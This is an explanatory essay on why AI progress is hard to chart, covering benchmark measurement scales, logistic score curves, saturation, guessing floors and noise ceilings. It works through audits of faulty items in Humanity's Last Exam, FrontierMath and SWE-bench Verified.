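# Why AI progress is hard to chart: meaningful units, predictable trends and the measures that come closest to both

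## What makes a capability score readable over time

Research on AI progress relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. A chart of progress plots these scores against the models' release dates. People reading the chart tend to ask how much better the models have become, whether progress is speeding up, and where the scores will go next. They can't tell from the percentages alone, because ten more points may not mean the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the chart as at the top.

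Two well-known charts show how much the apparent shape of AI progress depends on the y-axis. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has risen in roughly a straight line. The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, has grown exponentially. It measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* opens with the two charts side by side and calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". If that is right, the contrast between steady progress on one chart and explosive growth on the other mostly reflects the units each organisation chose.

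### How a benchmark ages

In the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein told Daniel Filan how benchmarks usually become saturated. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, but developers improve them until they score so near its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The practical maximum may be below 100%, because some questions contain mistakes that no model can be expected to get around. Rein called this a noise ceiling. He also worked on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions at roughly PhD level, and at the time of the interview, in September 2025, he thought it was mostly saturated or close to it.

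Each benchmark covers only a short period. To compare a model from 2017 with one from 2025, researchers had to informally estimate how much harder the difficult problems on one benchmark were than the simple problems on another. Rein found this messy, and people had different expectations. He said METR's project began as an attempt to "have a Y-axis", a single quantity that covers all those years.

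Floor and ceiling effects distort scores near the lowest and highest values a test can give. Two models that both score zero may differ a good deal, and both may have some ability in the field the test covers. Near the top, a trend line has to flatten as it approaches 100%, regardless of how the models change, so the flattening is not evidence that progress has slowed.

Scores are also harder to compare over time when test conditions change. One such condition is the harness, the software that provides a model's tools, memory, instructions and limits during a test. METR runs recent models in a loop where the model repeatedly reads its instructions and the state of a computer, chooses an action and uses a tool. GPT-2, the oldest model on METR's chart, fails completely in such a loop, Rein told Filan. For the easiest tasks, a researcher can instead check which of several answers GPT-2 rates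 as most likely, but Rein conceded that the comparison is then not perfectly direct. The earliest and latest points on a long trend line may therefore come from somewhat different experiments.

Researchers often try to give a score meaning by comparing it with a human baseline, the measured or estimated performance of people on the same task, including how long they take. This helps while the benchmark is in use, but *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that once researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the old baseline is of little use and they have to recruit people again.

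### Order, differences and ratios

In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by how freely one can relabel their numbers without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard account. Excluding scales that only sort things into classes, three types matter for a chart of progress.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner won by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, differences are also comparable. The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 30 to 40, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit because the conversion only stretches and shifts the scale. But the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees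 is not twice as hot as one at 30. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin or sprint times, also has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional who takes 10.

| Scale | Everyday example | What it can support on a chart of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places | The new model is better than the old one |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | This year's gain was larger than last year's, so progress is speeding up |
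| Ratio | Kelvin, sprint times | The new model is twice as capable; capability doubles every so many months |

The last two rows differ in whether the scale has a true zero. Suppose a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius in one hour and to 40 in the next. Any thermometer with equal intervals will show that the warming is speeding up, but the temperature has not doubled every hour. In kelvin it rose from 283 to 293 to 313, an increase of 3.5% and then 6.8%. Claims of exponential progress in AI also require a scale with a true zero, because doubling is meaningless without one.

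Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applied Stevens's scale types to AI. Leaderboard ranks are ordinal. A capability score from a statistical model of test results might be interval, though Perrier marks that example as hypothetical. His examples of ratio scales are training time, energy consumption and number of parameters, none of which is an ability.

Two models can't always be ranked by capability, because each may beat the other on some tasks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems in tiers of difficulty. In December 2025, one model appeared able to solve about 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% of those in the fourth, while another could solve 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight one gives the hard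 problems.

But people sometimes know more than how things rank. For this reason, Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, considers the division between ordinal and interval scales too coarse, and proposes to define the division by what researchers believe about the quantity. *General capability* gives an example. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and most people would say the second gap is much larger, even without a unit of democracy. Similarly, a person may be confident that one AI advance was bigger than another but have no idea by what factor.

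### The same results on three axes

Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 20, 40, 60 and 80% on the same benchmark. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 80% gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4. The last row of the table lists the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
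| Odds of success | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Log-odds | −1.39 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 1.39 |

Progress is steady in points, at 20 a year, but accelerates in odds, with yearly gains of 0.42, 0.83 and 2.5. In log-odds it is nearly steady, with gains of 0.98, 0.81 and 0.98. The newest model is four times as good as the oldest by its score and sixteen times as good by its odds. Every row is calculated from the same answers, and nothing in the results shows which row is the true measure of progress.

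Log-odds may look like an odd choice, but they come from the most common way of modelling test results. The logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three, and falls to 27% at one unit below. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap between ability and difficulty equals the log-odds of success. A one-unit gain in ability therefore raises the chance of success by 23 percentage points when ability starts equal to difficulty, but by only 7 when it starts two units above.

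*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a modest justification for using an S-shaped curve to relate accuracy to capability. It assumes that a model's accuracy rises about linearly with its capability, except where the benchmark is too hard and the score is 0%, or too easy and the score is 100%. Real transitions between these ranges are smoother, and an S-shaped curve reflects that. This is a sensible simplification, and benchmark scores do tend to follow something like an S over time. But the size of the unit depends on the chosen curve, so a researcher who chose a different one would get different intervals between capability scores from the same answers.

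A benchmark's designer can change the scores too. Suppose the four models took a test of 100 tasks, and the designer adds another 100 so easy that every model always succeeds. The scores become 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The oldest model's score rises from a quarter of the newest model's to two thirds of it. Vaintrob's main complaint about charts of benchmark scores is that the choice and weighting of tasks stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, and usually nobody knows which parts.

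### Two links between a score and what people care about

A benchmark score is, in a sense, already on a ratio scale, because 80 per cent is exactly four times 20 per cent. But hardly anyone cares about the percentage itself. *General capability* separates two steps that a reader has to take, from the score to what the test measures, and from there to what matters.

Suppose one pupil gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test and another gets four. We first have to decide whether ten questions are enough to show who is better at questions of this sort, since luck or a bad morning could explain the difference. We then have to decide separately how far answering such questions amounts to being good at mathematics. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how far a test measures the ability it is named after. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) counts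 construct validity among the properties that any meaningful quantitative claim requires, and finds that some safety benchmarks rest on chains of proxies whose validity nobody has justified.

A test can rank pupils fairly well even if it is only somewhat reliable and somewhat related to mathematics. A pupil who scores six is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four. But nobody would conclude that the first pupil is 50% better, because that would require the test to be almost perfectly reliable and its scores to track mathematical ability almost exactly.

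Sometimes a score closely tracks what people care about. Running 100 metres quickly is more or less what people mean by being fast, and winning games of chess is nearly the same as being good at chess, which is why ratings based on game results work so well. A stopwatch can also measure a footballer's running speed accurately, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer, even though speed helps. Most of what people hope or fear from AI resembles football more than sprinting. *General capability* points out that the value of a higher score also depends on the use. An autopilot that gives correct control inputs 99% of the time is useless, and all the value lies in the last fraction of a per cent. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, a success rate of 1% might already change the world, and further gains matter less. Because the same rise in score can be worth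 almost nothing in one setting and a great deal in another, no relabelling of the axis will suit both.

### What to ask of a measure

These considerations yield a fairly demanding list. A score that could carry the weight people put on it would meet the following conditions.

- Its unit means something to a person who has never seen the test, as an hour or a dollar does.
- Equal steps stand for equal improvements all along the scale.
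- The range is wide enough for several generations of models, with the early ones off the floor and the recent ones below the ceiling.
- Another reasonable choice of tasks would have given much the same result.
- The harness, the scoring and the human baselines stay constant, or somebody has measured what the changes did to the scores.
- The trend has predicted results that did not yet exist when somebody drew the line.

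*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is one attempt to meet the fourth condition directly. It rates tasks by the demands they make and uses those ratings to derive levels of difficulty and ability that are not specific to any population of test-takers. It then uses the ratings to predict success on individual questions, including questions from benchmarks not used in the fitting. Such predictions test a scale better than a good fit to old results does.

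The conditions also conflict with each other. Rein described a trade-off between small artificial tasks, which show exactly which skill a model has, and realistic tasks, whose results are easy to interpret but hard to break down into separate skills. He leaned towards realistic tasks because models seemed to him too inconsistent for fine-grained tests to give a clear picture. Using realistic tasks makes the first condition easier to meet but the fourth and fifth harder, because such tasks vary in more ways than anyone can control.

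Vaintrob sorts measures mainly by their units. She is most comfortable with what she calls natural metrics, which directly estimate a real-world quantity, such as METR's time horizon, how much faster people work with AI, or the profits an AI agent makes. Toy metrics are exact but narrow, with units specific to an activity. Examples are Elo ratings, which express chances of winning a game, and Brier scores, which grade probability forecasts. Most benchmarks are grab-bags, collections of tasks scored by the fraction completed. She puts FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam in this group, but makes a partial exception for collections that sample some kind of work in a principled way. In her view, grab-bags can rank models loosely and show that models have reached a milestone, but they cannot support a claim that progress has sped up, and their trend lines should not be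 extended. She adds that she did not vet the post carefully and has no real background in benchmarking. However, her core argument needs no special expertise, as the example of the four invented models shows.

A measure can have a meaningful unit without a regular trend, or the reverse. A model's response time is measured in seconds, a meaningful unit with a true zero. But it depends heavily on how much computing power the operator devotes to serving the model, so a chart of response times could rise or fall over the years without any change in what the models can do. Epoch AI's index has the opposite problem. It once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later gave it 150, because Epoch had changed the convention that sets the scale. A straight line through the scores stays straight under such a change, but a score of 150 has no meaning outside the index. A count of record-breaking models would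 be worse, because it rises by exactly one with every record, however small the improvement, and companies could double its slope by releasing their improvements in smaller portions.

A commenter on Vaintrob's article accepted that straight lines tend to stay straight on axes with natural units, but asked why they wouldn't also do so on a distorted axis, provided that the distortion is simple and has made the line straight so far. The commenter also asked whether she had a counterexample. The challenge is fair, because predicting the next model's score requires only a relation between date and score that keeps holding. The unit can be arbitrary, and the forecast may even be useful if people know which tasks go with which scores.

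The four invented models suggest how far the reply goes. Their scores lie exactly on a straight line when plotted in points and close to one when plotted in log-odds. Extended by a year, the first line gives 100% and the second about 91%. A year later they give 120%, which is impossible, and 96%. Both axes are simple and both lines were straight or nearly straight over the past results, so it takes new results to show which to trust. Anyone free to rescale the axis after seeing the data can make any rising record straight, so a straight line through past scores is weak evidence unless the axis was chosen beforehand. A run of successful forecasts is much stronger evidence, but even that would only justify further forecasts of the score. It would not show that equal steps on the axis are equal amounts of capability, so "progress is accelerating" would remain a statement about one particular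 axis.

Rein told Filan that he had been extremely sceptical of plotting AI progress against time, because progress depends on a few companies' seemingly haphazard decisions about money and chips. METR's steady trend surprised him, and he came to see it as closer to an economic regularity than to a property of a benchmark. He also cautioned that the growth in spending behind the trend might not last.

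### How temperature got its scale

Temperature is the most encouraging precedent, since it also began as a vague sense of more and less. In the same interview, Filan retold some of the history in Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, of which he had read most of one chapter. To mark a scale on a thermometer, people needed an event that always happens at the same temperature, but they needed a thermometer to check that it did. Early candidates for this fixed point included the hottest summer weather and the cold underground.

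Boiling water was a better reference point, once people allowed for air pressure, but its temperature still varied. One early thermometer has separate marks for mild boiling and for water "boiling vehemently", because the two differ in temperature. An investigator who wanted to isolate true boiling removed the air bubbles from the water and used the smoothest surfaces he could, and found that such water can rise far above 100 degrees before it boils. The temperature of the steam was much steadier, because ordinary air contains dust on which vapour can condense. Its regularity thus depends on the kind of imperfection the investigator had tried to remove. Filan wondered whether AI capabilities might be similar, erratic on any single task but regular across many, though he acknowledged that the idea might appeal to him simply because he had read a book and liked it.

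The liquids in thermometers also caused trouble. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure, so mercury thermometers have a floor and alcohol thermometers a ceiling. Neither liquid expands in perfect proportion to temperature, so scales based on them disagree systematically. *General capability* argues that the solution came from improving measurement and theory together, rather than from finding the right liquid. Crude thermometers were good enough to reveal regularities, theorists explained the regularities, and the theory showed how to correct the thermometers. After enough rounds, thermodynamics supplied a zero that didn't depend on any liquid. Hardness has a similar but shorter history. The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by which can scratch which, while later methods such as those of Brinell and Vickers allow hardness to be measured on a ratio scale, according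 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

Measuring AI has some advantages over the early study of heat and over testing people. Models do not tire, and researchers can reset them and repeat a test as often as they can pay for it. But the liquids used in thermometers roughly agree with one another, because they all expand nearly linearly with temperature, while measures of AI can differ even in the shape of the curve, as Epoch's index and METR's horizon do. AI also has no obvious fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water. Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the current models, so the tests change along with the models.

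Without fixed points, researchers can still check whether two instruments agree. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) tries this on a small scale by testing models on sequences to continue, where the difficulty of each item depends on the length of its description under a chosen reference model. If the resulting abilities lie on a ratio scale, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same factor, as in a conversion from kelvin to rankine, which both start at absolute zero. An added offset, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, would mean that the zero was arbitrary. The trial compares the abilities of twelve models by Pearson correlation, which cannot detect an offset because it is perfect for any rising straight line. Researchers would also have to check whether the line passes through zero. The paper presents the exercise only as an empirical check on whether a ratio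 scale is possible.

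## Why percentage scores flatten and bend

Suppose we could measure each model's ability on a scale with equal units. Percentage scores would still bend, even if the models improved at a steady rate. Given the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties, the logistic curve is enough to show why.

### One rate of progress on three charts

In an invented example, ability rises by one unit a year, from −4 to +4, and the same nine models take three benchmarks. Every task on the uniform benchmark has a difficulty of 0. On the split benchmark, half the tasks have a difficulty of −3 and half +3. On the graded benchmark, difficulties are spread evenly from −6 to +6. A model's expected score is its average chance of success over all the tasks. For example, a model with an ability of −1 is two units above the split benchmark's easy tasks and four units below its hard ones. It has an 88% chance of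 success on each easy task and a 2% chance on each hard one, so its expected score is 45%.

| Ability | Uniform benchmark | Split benchmark | Graded benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 13% | 18% |
| −3 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| −2 | 12% | 37% | 33% |
| −1 | 27% | 45% | 42% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 73% | 55% | 58% |
| +2 | 88% | 63% | 67% |
| +3 | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| +4 | 98% | 87% | 82% |

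On the uniform benchmark, the same yearly improvement adds 3 points at first, 23 in the middle and 3 at the end. An observer would probably report a slow start, a breakthrough and a plateau. Forecasts would go wrong in different ways depending on when they were made. The first four scores roughly double every year, which suggests exponential growth. The scores of 27, 50 and 73% lie on a straight line that would soon pass 100%.

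On the split benchmark, by contrast, scores rise by 12 points a year, slow to 5 points a year around the middle, and then speed up again. They slow because the models have nearly finished the easy tasks but are not yet good enough for the hard ones, and the benchmark has no tasks in between to register their progress. A reader could mistake this for a period when developers ran out of ideas. Only the graded benchmark gives a nearly straight line, at about 8 points a year, because its designer spaced the tasks evenly. Its line would bend too once the models' ability approached +6.

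On a logistic curve, a small gain in ability raises a model's chance of success on a task, p, at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of ability. The rate is 0.25 when ability equals difficulty, about 0.10 when they are two units apart and less than 0.02 at four units. A benchmark score therefore rises fastest while models pass the difficulty level at which the designer put the most tasks. The shape of the score curve depends on how the designer spread the difficulty of the tasks as well as on the rate of progress.

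A plateau on a real benchmark is harder to interpret. Different models struggle with different tasks, and there is no independent scale of ability to check the benchmark against. We see only the scores, not the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties. Breaking the score down by estimated difficulty helps a little. If models solve nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, a shortage of tasks in between is a plausible explanation for the plateau.

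### Guessing floors and noise ceilings

The three invented benchmarks run from 0 to 100%, but many real ones have a narrower range. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, blind guessing earns about 25%. This is the guessing floor. Wrong answer keys create the noise ceiling at the other end. A simple formula combines the two:

expected score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × P(success)

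With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 60% instead of 50%, and the largest yearly gain on the uniform benchmark shrinks from 23 points to 16.

The guessing floor also distorts ratios. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects with four options per question. Scores on it almost doubled, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. If we assume that each model either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the share of answers it knew more than tripled, from about 25% to about 82%. This assumption is crude because models can often rule out an option or two, but the raw ratio is no better justified.

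Humanity's Last Exam shows both effects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025 as a test of expert knowledge, and its final version has 2,500 questions. In an early version, 24% of the questions were multiple choice, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*. With five options each, guessing would earn about 5% on the whole test. The best model at launch scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), which left little room between guessing and the top score to tell models apart. Scale AI warned in *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* (2025) that small differences between scores this low were not meaningful. On its leaderboard of 1 April 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), seven models with scores from 6.58 to 8.61% shared fourth place.

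The exam's highest achievable score is harder to determine. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's biology and chemistry answers against published literature and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and that about a fifth of the answers depended on interpretation. If roughly 30% of those 321 answers are wrong and the rest of the exam's are right, a perfect test-taker would score about 96%. But other subjects have errors too. A later review of the whole exam revised 1,143 questions and left 689 marked as uncertain. Eight leading models then scored 7 to 10 points higher on average than they had on the original.

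Ríos traces many of the errors to the way the organisers selected questions. They kept only questions that leading models failed, and a model that answers correctly still fails if the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the filter removes 76 sound questions and keeps the other 19, along with all 5 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Careful review can remove faulty questions, but The Decoder reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer fully. Filtering questions this way gives a new benchmark low starting scores, but it can also lower the highest score that a model can reach by answering correctly.

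A score close to the noise ceiling is also ambiguous. Once a model can answer nearly all the sound questions, it can gain more points only by matching errors in the answer key, for example because it saw them in training, so a score above the ceiling would be suspicious.

### When the last points matter

Small gains near the top of a scale can matter a great deal. A rise from 98 to 99% looks negligible on a chart but halves the number of failures. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, the same rise in each step's success rate increases the chance of finishing from 67 to 82%.

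*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured this directly with 544 simple prompts, such as counting the objects in a picture, grouped into families of four closely related variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly in single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5 to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Independent errors would produce a drop of about this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time.

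The paper also reports a more lenient score, which credits a model if it succeeds at least once in four tries. All five models reached 100% on this measure. The value of improving on a single-attempt score of 97% depends on the user. Further progress on these prompts would be worth very little to someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a programmer with a reliable automatic check, but most of the useful improvement is still to come for someone who has to trust every answer without checking it.

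### How long benchmarks have lasted

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, served computer vision researchers for most of the 2010s. In its annual contest, a program could name five labels per picture, and the winner included the right one for about 72% of the pictures in 2010 and nearly 98% in 2017, the contest's last year. Language benchmarks did not last as long. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, came out in April 2018. The model BERT scored 80.5 that October, and RoBERTa scored 88.5 in July 2019, above the human baseline of 87.1. The harder SuperGLUE followed in May 2019 with a human baseline of 89.8, which DeBERTa passed in January 2021 with 90.3. MMLU came out in September 2020, and by January 2025 leading models scored above 90% on it, which *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives as a reason for building a harder test.

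Scores on that harder test rose quickly. In February 2025, weeks after the release, OpenAI's deep research agent reached 26.6%, compared with about 9% for the previous leaders (Fortune, 2025). The agent could spend up to half an hour on research, so part of the jump came from the way it worked. A year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the best score, 48.4%, according to Live Science. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5% on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models.

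Scores rose 40 points in the first thirteen months and 7 in the next six, which suggests a sharp slowdown. However, Deep Think's score and Artificial Analysis's own measurements may come from different test conditions, and part of the slowdown may come from questions with faulty answer keys, on which models can hardly improve.

By late October 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved the original exam to its list of legacy tests, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its current methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, instead uses HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this selection and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. The selection evidently still separates strong models, but the 68% does not belong on the same curve as the earlier 55.5%.

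Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost nothing to near the maximum even faster. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. In May 2025, 3.0% was still a competitive score for a leading model. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 95.0% for its own model, GPT-6 Astra.

Whether progress sped up or slowed between those dates depends on which December 2025 result is used as the middle point. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the puzzles, then listed three leaders. The winner of its public competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per task. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system that used Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly scored 54%. With Opus 4.5 as the middle point, progress sped up from about 5 percentage points a month to about 6, though in log-odds it slowed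 slightly. With the refinement system, progress slowed on both scales. The three points being compared come from different setups, so they can't settle whether progress was accelerating.

### Measuring saturation across sixty benchmarks

The histories of famous benchmarks could be misleading, since people remember the ones that models mastered quickly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them drawn from developers' reports and widely cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level that seems achievable. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the leading models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near that level, for example if they all score 30%. Scores on a stagnated benchmark might spread out again when a new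 kind of model arrives.

To measure this, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the gap's standard error, which expresses how much the difference could vary by chance. Calling the result R, they define the saturation index as

S = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the leaders are tied and falls towards 0 as they separate. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years. This increase with age was not statistically significant in the simple comparison, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of several properties together.

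The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how the saturation index is calculated. The standard error normally depends on the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. If the best model scores 92% on a 2,500-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%, their method treats the test as having 50 questions and gives an index of 0.88, which counts as high saturation. Using all 2,500 gives an index of 0.002, which means the test separates the leading models very well. When Akhtar and colleagues checked such choices, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their results are therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

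The index also measures only whether the top models' scores are close together. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a benchmark that models have solved from one on which they are all stuck. The finding that larger tests saturate less is also partly a result of the formula. If a benchmark has an index of 0.8, quadrupling the number of questions while the scores stay the same lowers the index to 0.64. Adding questions is still useful advice for designers, because it makes small differences visible, but the finding does not mean that models find large tests harder to master.

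Many designers keep their questions secret so that models can't memorise them. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this delays saturation, but their four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones, were too few to rule out a benefit. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. The paper cites ARC-AGI as an example of a durable benchmark, but the 95% score on its second version suggests that such durability can end abruptly.

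### Why the pieces don't join up

Each benchmark lasts only a few years, and scores from successive benchmarks can't be joined into one long curve because the tests differ in difficulty. Leading models scored above 90% on MMLU and below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam in the same month, so a line through both scores would falsely suggest a collapse in ability. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its combined index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported, although no model had become worse.

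Researchers can connect the scales of an old benchmark and its replacement by testing the same models on both, but they need an accurate distance between the models. At the changeover, models usually score near the ceiling of the old test and the floor of the new one, where that distance is hard to measure. Suppose all tasks on the old test have difficulty 0 and all tasks on the new one have difficulty 6. A model with ability 3 scores 95% on the old test and 5% on the new one, while a model one unit better scores 98% and 12%. If the old test has 100 questions, the standard error of the 3-point difference on it is 2.6 points, so that test can barely show that the models differ, let alone by how much. Statistical linking works better when many benchmarks with different difficulty ranges overlap.

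A chain of benchmarks doesn't help forecast progress either. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who saw speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated those for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Forecasting benchmark scores for the models of 2035 is harder still, because nobody has yet written tests that would challenge them.

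### What percentages are good for

Ranking models requires only an ordinal scale, so stretching or compressing the axis doesn't change their order. Two models need to take the same test under the same conditions and differ by more than the noise. Scale AI's leaderboard ranks each model at one plus the number of models whose 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. This makes ties common, which is appropriate when scores are too close to separate. The ranking still applies only to that test's mix of tasks.

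Percentages can also mark milestones. Humanity's Last Exam stated at its launch that models might plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The best score in February 2026 was 48.4%, so the forecast was slightly too optimistic. Checking it requires a stable test and an agreed threshold, but not equal units. Saturation can be a milestone too. Akhtar and colleagues stress that if a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined task, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task.

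However, the milestone applies only to the task tested, and people easily read more into it. Scale AI says that high accuracy on its exam would demonstrate expert performance on closed-ended questions, but not the ability to do independent research. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

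## How changed tasks, scoring and test conditions break a trend line

When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, the new name on the chart shows that the test has changed. Scores are easier to misread when a benchmark keeps its name but its questions, its scoring or the software around the model change. A line through the old and new scores then mixes changes in the models with changes in the test.

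### Corrected problems in FrontierMath

Until June 2026, the fourth tier of FrontierMath had 50 research-level problems. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), dated 12 June, lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the first three tiers. In Tier 4, 12 of the 50 problems were corrected and 7 were removed, which left 43.

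The best Tier 4 scores in May and September come from different sets of problems, so the rise from 48% to 97.6% doesn't show that the share of solved problems doubled in four months. OpenAI rounded the September score to 98% when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

The revision alone could have moved the May model's score from 48% to anywhere between roughly 39% and 85%. Epoch scores models on 41 of the 43 problems because the other two are public, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of 41. If the same two were already public in May, the May model's 48% means it solved 23 of 48. If it failed all 19 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, but could solve the 12 corrected versions, it would score 35 of 41, or 85%. If it instead solved the seven problems that were removed, and its other results stayed the same, it would score 16 of 41, or 39%. Astra's lead over the May model on the same problems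 could therefore be as small as 12 points or as large as 59.

Epoch has since run some older models on the corrected set. Their scores rose and their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. So the errors had mostly lowered scores, and part of the apparent jump between May and September probably comes from the corrections.

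### Two audits of coding tests

Faulty tasks can bend a trend line even if they never change. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the issue and the code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown.

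OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the hidden tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description had left out.
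- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to tasks chosen because a model failed them, which raises the share of faulty ones, as with Humanity's Last Exam. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true rate for the benchmark may be higher, because some tasks that o3 solved could also be faulty, for example if their tests are so lenient that a wrong fix passes. If the 82 tasks are impossible and the rest are sound, the highest score a model could honestly earn is about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, is close to that limit, so the slowdown is poor evidence that coding ability had stopped improving.

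But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification code. These results are good evidence of leakage, but they don't show how many points it added to any model's score.

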